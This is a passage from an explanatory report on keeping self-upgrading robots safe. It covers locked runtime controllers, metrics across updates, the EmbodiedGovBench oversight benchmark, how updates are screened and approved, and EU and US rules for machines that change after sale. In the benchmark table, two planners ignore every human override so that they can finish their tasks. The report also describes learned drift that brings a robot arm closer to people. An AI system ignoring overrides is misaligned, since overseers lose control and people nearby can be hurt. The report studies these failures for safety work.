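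Engineers could reduce testing by updating less often, collecting a month of lessons into one version. They could also test only what an update might affect, but this is risky when a change in one part of a robot alters the conditions for the others. Monthly versions would make a robot arm slower to learn where someone likes their cup. That delay seems acceptable for a change to the arm's main network, but not for a reversible setting whose whole range engineers have already tested.

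### A fixed controller that overrides the learned one

Another way to reduce testing is to make some guarantees independent of the learned policy. In runtime assurance, a separate controller checks every command and overrides any that would break a fixed limit. Engineers test this controller thoroughly once, then lock it. When the robot later changes its policy, no one has to prove again that its arm stays within the limit.

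A control barrier function is one way to build such a controller. For an arm that must stay 30 centimetres from a person, a simple version is:

```
greatest speed towards the person = k · (distance − 0.3 m)
```

If k is 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 80 centimetres from the person, at up to 0.2 metres per second at 40 centimetres, and not at all at 30. The allowed speed falls to zero before the arm crosses the limit, whatever the policy commands. If the person leans in, the arm has to back away. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version that predicts people's hand movements and widens the margin when the prediction is uncertain.

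Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, pointed out that traditional safety assessment assumes a finished system and foreseeable conditions, and that neither assumption holds for a robot that learns on the job. They concluded that each newly learned task, and the learning process itself, needs its own assurance. A safe demonstration does not ensure that the robot will do the task safely, because its body differs from its teacher's and it may reach the same result with different movements. Some of the checking therefore has to happen while the robot works. This has the advantage that a monitor needs to check only what the robot is doing now, not everything it might do.

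Feng, Zhang and colleagues likewise call for runtime assurance and hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands. They note that checking an instruction's wording does not establish whether the resulting movement respects physical limits. For example, a robot told to "put the cup by his hand" may swing its arm past the person's face while moving the cup, even though the instruction contains nothing harmful.

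The guarantee depends on the controller having accurate information about the robot and its surroundings. If the controller relies on the same perception software that the robot updates, a bad update can make both the policy and the controller fail to detect a person. The controller should therefore have its own sensors, or at least perception software that the robot can't change, and someone should check its model of the robot's body whenever the hardware changes.

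Runtime assurance also covers only hazards that engineers can express as limits on measurable quantities. It would not have stopped the third update. The policy would still steer the arm close to the person, along the edge of the permitted zone. But the controller would intervene more often, and a rising count of interventions is a useful sign that the policy has changed for the worse.

CBF-RL instead teaches the policy the safety limit during training, after which the G1 needed no separate safety filter. A robot that keeps learning would lose the main benefit of a separate filter this way, because a later update can weaken what the policy learned. A locked controller is safer for such a robot, even if it seems redundant at first.

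SafeFall, by Nguyen and colleagues, is a safeguard for when all others have failed. It predicts when a humanoid's fall has become unavoidable and switches to a policy that spreads the impact and protects vulnerable parts. Researchers tested it on a full-sized robot in falls at 3 metres a second. It limits the damage if a bad update makes the robot fall, but it doesn't help decide whether to accept the update.

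### Measuring a robot over its lifetime

Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures that follow a self-upgrading robot through a series of updates:

- *Adaptation rate* is 1 divided by the number of updates the robot needs to recover after something changes.
- *Transient cost* is the total performance lost while it recovers.
- *Forgetting rate* is the average gap between the robot's best past performance on each skill and its performance now.
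- *Safety-regression rate* is the share of updates that leave the robot outside its protected limits.

Suppose a robot arm delivers 20 cups a day, and then someone rearranges the furniture. Deliveries fall to 10, then rise to 14, 17 and 19 over three daily updates. If 95 per cent of the old performance counts as recovery, the arm recovered in three updates, so its adaptation rate is 1/3. The transient cost is the total shortfall, 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 20 cups.

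The forgetting rate needs more careful reading because it is an average across skills. Suppose an arm's reliability at stopping when touched falls from 100 to 60 per cent while its nine other skills stay the same. The forgetting rate is then only 4 percentage points. Reports should therefore give the result for each safety skill separately.

The safety-regression rate counts an update that brings the arm a centimetre too close the same as one that makes the arm hit someone. It also depends on which limits are listed as protected, so if nobody had listed distance from the person, the rate would still be zero after the third update.

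Nguyen and colleagues think the most important gap in the field is the lack of a benchmark for self-upgrading humanoids. They think building one is mainly an engineering job, since simulators and suitable test tasks already exist. The benchmark would have to distinguish between a robot that learns slowly and one that faced a harder change.

### A simulated test of oversight

The nearest existing benchmark, *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), measures whether people can control a robot's software when conditions change. The researchers tested four planning systems in 125 simulated home scenarios, 25 each for forbidden actions, changed conditions, recovery from faults, software upgrades and human override. In about a fifth of the scenarios, no action could satisfy every rule, so even a careful system would lose points.

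One planner considered only whether it would finish the task. Two imitated the well-known designs SayCan, which picks actions that seem feasible, and Code as Policies, which writes programs to control the robot. The fourth was the task-only planner with a log and added checks on permissions, software versions and changed conditions. The table gives average results in per cent.

| What Qin and colleagues measured | Task only | SayCan-style | Code-writing | With added checks |
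|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrades detected | 40 | 68 | 40 | 100 |
| Permission violations after an upgrade | 50 | 28 | 47 | 0 |
| Score for adapting the plan to an upgrade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Human overrides detected | 0 | 0 | 56 | 100 |
| Human overrides obeyed | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Tasks completed in the override scenarios | 100 | 100 | 92 | 52 |
| Faults handled without wider disruption | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
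| Tasks completed in the recovery scenarios | 48 | 48 | 48 | 44 |

In the override tests, two planners ignored every human order and completed every task, so a benchmark that counted only finished tasks would have ranked them first. The planner with added checks obeyed every order and finished about half of the tasks. It presumably left some unfinished because it was told to stop.

The upgrade results show that noticing a change is easier than adapting to it. The planner with added checks detected every upgrade and broke no permissions, but scored only 32 for adapting its plan. The recovery scenarios are almost uninformative because simply retrying counted as good recovery. Qin and colleagues say the scenarios need harder cases with several faults in a row.

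The planner with added checks leads partly because its added parts correspond closely to what the benchmark measures. Qin and colleagues have also designed control software of this kind. Including the two imitated designs makes the comparison fairer, but both imitations were simplified. A planner with no violations in the 25 scenarios could still have a true violation rate of about 11 per cent. The experimenters supplied all the upgrades, so the benchmark doesn't show how a robot would handle changes it had made to itself. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet linked the benchmark's scores to fewer problems in real use.

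### Who approves the updates

Even if every test worked, somebody would still have to decide which updates to keep. If a thousand robots each proposed one update a night and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would occupy about 21 people for eight hours a day. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless changes in a row are also likely to miss a harmful one. In the 96-robot study, nobody approved individual versions.

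Automatic screening can reduce the number of updates people have to review. ShieldAgent, a program that checks software agents against written safety policies, found 90.1 per cent of violations in tests cited by Nguyen and colleagues, who suggest that something similar could check robots' updates. Suppose a screening program catches 90 per cent of bad updates and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones. If 10 of 1,000 nightly updates are bad, it flags about 59, of which 9 are bad. People then review those 59 updates instead of all 1,000, but one bad update still gets through each night.

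OpenAI has built a comparable system for monitoring its own models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which alert people to likely violations. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

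By default, a robot should pause an update if doubts about it remain unresolved. This usually causes little disruption, because the robot can carry on with the old version while the update waits for approval. But if the update repairs a dangerous fault, the robot should stop the affected task until someone has reviewed the repair.

Different updates need different reviewers. A user knows whether they wanted the cup lower but not whether retraining has weakened the arm's response to touch, which an engineer can test without knowing the user's preferences. Users could approve changes to their own preferences within fixed limits, while engineers approve changes to the main network, perception or body model. Changes to the objective or the protected list should need approval from both. Small, reversible changes that pass every test could go through automatically, with a person inspecting a random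 sample.

Reviewers could also approve the update process in advance instead of each result. Safety engineers already have a suitable tool, the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for the arm might argue that any update is acceptable if it leaves the locked controller unchanged, stays within a certain distance of the approved version and causes no loss on the protected list. Reviewers would then need evidence only that each new version meets those conditions. If a technician fitted a new gripper, the argument would no longer hold, and updates would stop until someone revised it.

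Software developers have begun to use safety cases for models that are still in training. OpenAI discussed this in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and describes a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to public release. This is the company's own account, and it covers models that staff develop in stages, whereas a robot might propose a new version of itself every night.

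Approval can't be final, because tests can miss failures that later appear in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. A robot's protected list could grow in the same way. After the first complaint that an arm passes too close, engineers would add distance from people to the list and rerun the test on every stored version, including those they had already approved.

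## What do laws and safety standards demand of machines that change after sale?

Most of the checks that researchers propose for self-upgrading robots are voluntary. Compulsory checks come mainly from product safety law, which traditionally has a manufacturer assess a machine once, before sale, and declare that it meets a list of requirements. A robot that learns can keep changing for years after this conformity assessment, and lawmakers have only recently begun to write rules for such changes.

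### Self-evolving machines in EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It mentions "self-evolving behaviour" by name but does not define it. The phrase clearly fits a robot arm that retrains itself every night. It is less clear whether it fits an arm that the manufacturer retrains from logged corrections, as Physical Intelligence does with RECAP. Machines with such behaviour must meet three special requirements:

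- *Limits.* The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- *Records.* Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.
- *Correction.* It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.

How much the limits protect people depends on how the manufacturer defines them. If the cup-carrying arm's task is "carrying household objects" and its space is everything within reach, a learned route past someone's face breaks no limit. The same route would break a limit if the space excluded a zone around a seated person's head.

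The correction requirement is close to a legal duty of corrigibility, but the text does not specify who must be able to make the correction. A robot arm that only the manufacturer's engineers can retrain might meet the requirement, even if its owner cannot undo anything it has learned.

For all machines, the regulation also forbids the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations, including during learning. A strict reading would rule out most learning in a robot arm that handles hot coffee, because almost any new route could scald someone. Under a more workable reading, the manufacturer fixes the limits of the safety functions beforehand and learning may not alter them, which amounts to a locked controller.

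The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. This wording does not clearly cover goal drift, since nobody intends it. Other provisions partly address it, for example by requiring that errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations. But a manufacturer that assessed only its planned improvements could argue that it had met the risk assessment requirement.

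Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need an independent assessment. One is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions. Another category covers learning safety systems inside a complete machine.

This duty applies only when a safety function itself relies on learning. If an arm learns its routes but a fixed controller keeps it away from people, no outside body has to examine the learning. The rule gives manufacturers a reason to keep safety functions separate from learned behaviour, which is good engineering, but nobody outside the company has to check whether the learned routes are getting worse.

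### What the AI Act requires of systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers many industries and places its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Qin and colleagues describe autonomous robots as high-risk under the Act, but the category is narrower than that. AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component, or is itself the product, and if product law requires an independent assessment. Three of the Act's articles are especially relevant to learning systems:

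- *Article 14* requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and bring it to a safe halt. The design must also help them to stay aware of their own tendency to over-trust it.
- *Article 15* covers feedback loops. If a system keeps learning after sale, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.
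- *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes that the provider settled in advance and documented at the first assessment.

A person who leans back whenever a robot's arm comes near is part of a feedback loop. But the phrase "biased outputs" fits loan decisions better than arm movements, so a court might have to decide whether it covers an arm that passes a little closer to the person each month.

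These articles will not apply directly to robots that count as machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply, so that manufacturers would not face overlapping rules. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect a list of the AI Act's articles. The list includes Articles 14 and 15 and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, but not Article 43.

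Machinery law has its own test for a substantial modification, but the test is poorly suited to learning. A change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for either protective devices that require changes to the safety control system or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. The test works well if someone bolts a much heavier gripper to an arm. But if the arm learns a dangerous route, the remedy is more likely to be retraining or rollback, so the change might not count as substantial however dangerous it is.

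The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have started to apply in August 2026.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 9 December 2026 | New EU liability rules cover products placed on the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to listed uses of AI, such as recruitment |
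| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products; the added machinery requirements must apply by now |

The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for about eighteen months without the requirements meant to replace the AI Act's. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with risks at work, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that machinery law also has no harmonised standards for AI yet. Products that meet these official technical standards are presumed to comply with the law. Until they exist, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and should take the state of science and technology into account to avoid liability.

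Medical devices remain under the AI Act's full high-risk rules. A robot arm sold to help stroke patients practise lifting a cup would therefore generally come under Article 43, while the same arm sold to a factory would not. This may change, as the Commission has proposed moving medical devices out of those rules too. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's trade association, welcomes the proposal.

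### Approving changes in advance

US medical device law has the most developed procedure for approving changes before they happen. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on their use for AI software two years later. A manufacturer submits the plan when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may later make the changes it describes without applying again. The guidance recommends that a plan contain:

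- *A description of the modifications*, which specifies each change, whether it will happen automatically, and whether it will be the same on every device.
- *A modification protocol*, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it against fixed criteria and release the update.
- *An impact assessment*, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

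The device must keep its intended use, and an update that fails its tests cannot go ahead under the plan.

A rehabilitation robot that supports a patient's arm during exercises would suit this approach. A hypothetical plan might let the robot provide 20 to 60 per cent of the effort and, after a test on recorded sessions, change its share by up to 5 percentage points a week. The plan would cover reducing support from 50 to 45 per cent, but not starting to exercise the patient's legs.

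For a surgical robot, a plan could cover retraining the camera software that marks blood vessels for the surgeon and testing it on a fixed set of images. If the robot began to cut near those vessels on its own, that would be a new use requiring a new application.

These examples work because someone can name the changes beforehand. A plan is much harder to write for a large network that learns from whatever happens in a home, because its manufacturer can't list what it will learn. The plan could still set limits and tests, like a safety case for the update process, but regulators would know much less about how the updates would change the robot.

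Even a good plan can miss effects outside the device it covers. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and others use the score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. The first system's provider retrains it on newer patient data, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate. The other systems now receive scores unlike those their makers validated them on, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed them. The same could happen inside a robot if a plan covers its perception but not the control policy that depends on it.

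Schnurr also points out that a provider can choose the scope of the first assessment strategically. The more changes it describes as planned, the fewer need reassessment later. The FDA can limit this by rejecting vague plans. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer foresaw or planned it, and for most machines no outside body reviews the plan. A manufacturer might therefore claim that "the arm will learn new routes" covers every route the arm ever learns.

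### Standards for industrial robots and humanoids

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for robot manufacturers and another for the companies that install robots in workplaces. The 2025 revision made its requirements for safety functions more explicit, added cybersecurity, and incorporated earlier guidance on robots that work close to people. It refers to collaborative applications rather than collaborative robots because an arm that is safe to work beside during one task may be dangerous during another, such as when it holds a knife instead of a sponge.

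That idea suits learning robots because a new task can make a robot unsafe without any change to its hardware. But the standard relies on the installer to describe the application, assess its risks and validate it before use. If a robot changes its own application, someone has to notice the change before anyone can repeat the assessment. The standard also excludes consumer products. ISO 13482, which Qin and colleagues list as the safety standard for personal care robots, is a closer fit for a cup-carrying arm at home.

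Humanoids raise a different problem, because a robot that balances on two legs falls over when it loses power. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. The European Union's Machinery Regulation already allows some controlled stopping. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. The regulation also says a machine must not drop what it is holding. A humanoid could crouch before its motors lose power, and an arm could set down a cup.

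### A home robot that learns a new route

Suppose a family in the EU buys a newly made robot arm that carries cups in February 2027. The arm retrains itself at night, and in August it learns to deliver faster by passing close to a seated person. In September it spills coffee on him.

The Machinery Regulation may not apply to a robot arm used at home. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, and it is debatable whether a robot arm counts as a household appliance. If it does, the duties to limit, record and correct self-evolving behaviour would not apply, even though the arm works among children and untrained adults. EU rules on electrical, radio and consumer products would still require the arm to be safe. The General Product Safety Regulation lists learning functions among the things to consider, but it has no equally detailed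 duties for them.

The AI Act is unlikely to fill this gap. Radio equipment remains under its full high-risk rules, but the European Union's Omnibus clarifies that a product does not count as high-risk if it needs independent assessment only for risks such as radio interference. The rules also come too late for this arm. If a high-risk model was lawfully on sale before they apply, its manufacturer may keep selling it without meeting them until the design changes significantly. The Omnibus does not specify whether a year of a robot's updates to itself counts as a design change.

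| Rules | Do they apply to this arm? | What they mean for the learned route |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Only if the arm is not an excluded household appliance | The route is unlawful if it leaves the defined task or space, or alters a safety limit |
| AI Act's high-risk rules | Probably not, and not before August 2028 | A substantial change would need a new assessment unless the provider had documented it in advance |
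| ISO 10218 | No | Someone should assess each application before use |
| FDA change plans | Only for a medical device sold in the US | The change must fall within an authorised plan |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes | The arm's ability to learn counts in deciding whether it is defective |

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, is the clearest law on who is responsible for the burn. It requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products, including software, even if the manufacturer was not careless. When courts decide whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale.

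A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. That defence would defeat many claims about learned behaviour, so the directive removes it for defects in software that the manufacturer still controls. A manufacturer is generally considered to control a product that it can still update. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, add that a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. If another company supplied a defective vision-language-action model that caused the spill, the injured person can claim against that company too.

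The family would probably not be responsible merely because the arm learned its new route from their habits. If they had ignored clear warnings, national law could reduce their compensation. The manufacturer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This argument is now harder to make because it must hold for the whole period in which the manufacturer controlled the product, and some countries may not allow it at all.

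The injured person still has to prove that the arm was defective and that the defect caused the burn. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. These powers help a great deal with a neural network, where even the manufacturer may struggle to explain the route. But the arm's decision records may be gone before a claim is brought, because people have three years from learning of the damage to bring one, while the Machinery Regulation requires the records to be kept for only one year. The Regulation also reserves them for showing national authorities that the machine complies, so it is unclear whether an injured person could obtain them.

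If the arm had come closer every month and made the man uncomfortable, but had not injured him or damaged anything, he would normally have no claim under the directive.

### Are the existing rules enough?

Those who think so can point to that liability. A company that must pay for burns regardless of what its robot has learned has a strong reason to control the learning, and no regulator needs to predict which method it will use. General duties also stay relevant longer than detailed ones, since rules written for today's retraining methods could be obsolete by the time a robot reaches the end of its life. DIGITALEUROPE argues that AI requirements belong in the laws for each type of product, and machinery inspectors are likely to know more about moving arms than a general AI regulator.

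EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposes the Omnibus as a rollback of safeguards in its statement *AI Omnibus deal*, and its concerns include the transfer of machinery. How much protection the transfer removes will depend on the requirements the Commission writes. The gaps for home robots and unplanned drift are harder to dismiss because they come from the existing wording.

Schnurr observes that the AI Act's rule on changes of purpose works when a person decides to use a system for something new, but not when the new purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour. For example, the cup-carrying arm might learn that its owner takes tablets with breakfast and start bringing them, although nobody decided to turn it into a medical aid. It might then bring the wrong tablets.

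On balance, the existing rules decide reasonably well who pays after a robot injures someone in the EU. They are much weaker at catching a gradual change before an injury, because so much depends on how the manufacturer defines the task, the space and the planned changes. The Commission could improve this with the requirements due by August 2028, for instance by making manufacturers of self-evolving machines submit a specific change plan and show that each update stays within it. It could not use those requirements to bring excluded home robots under the Machinery Regulation, because the Omnibus lets it add safety requirements to an annex but not change which products the regulation covers.
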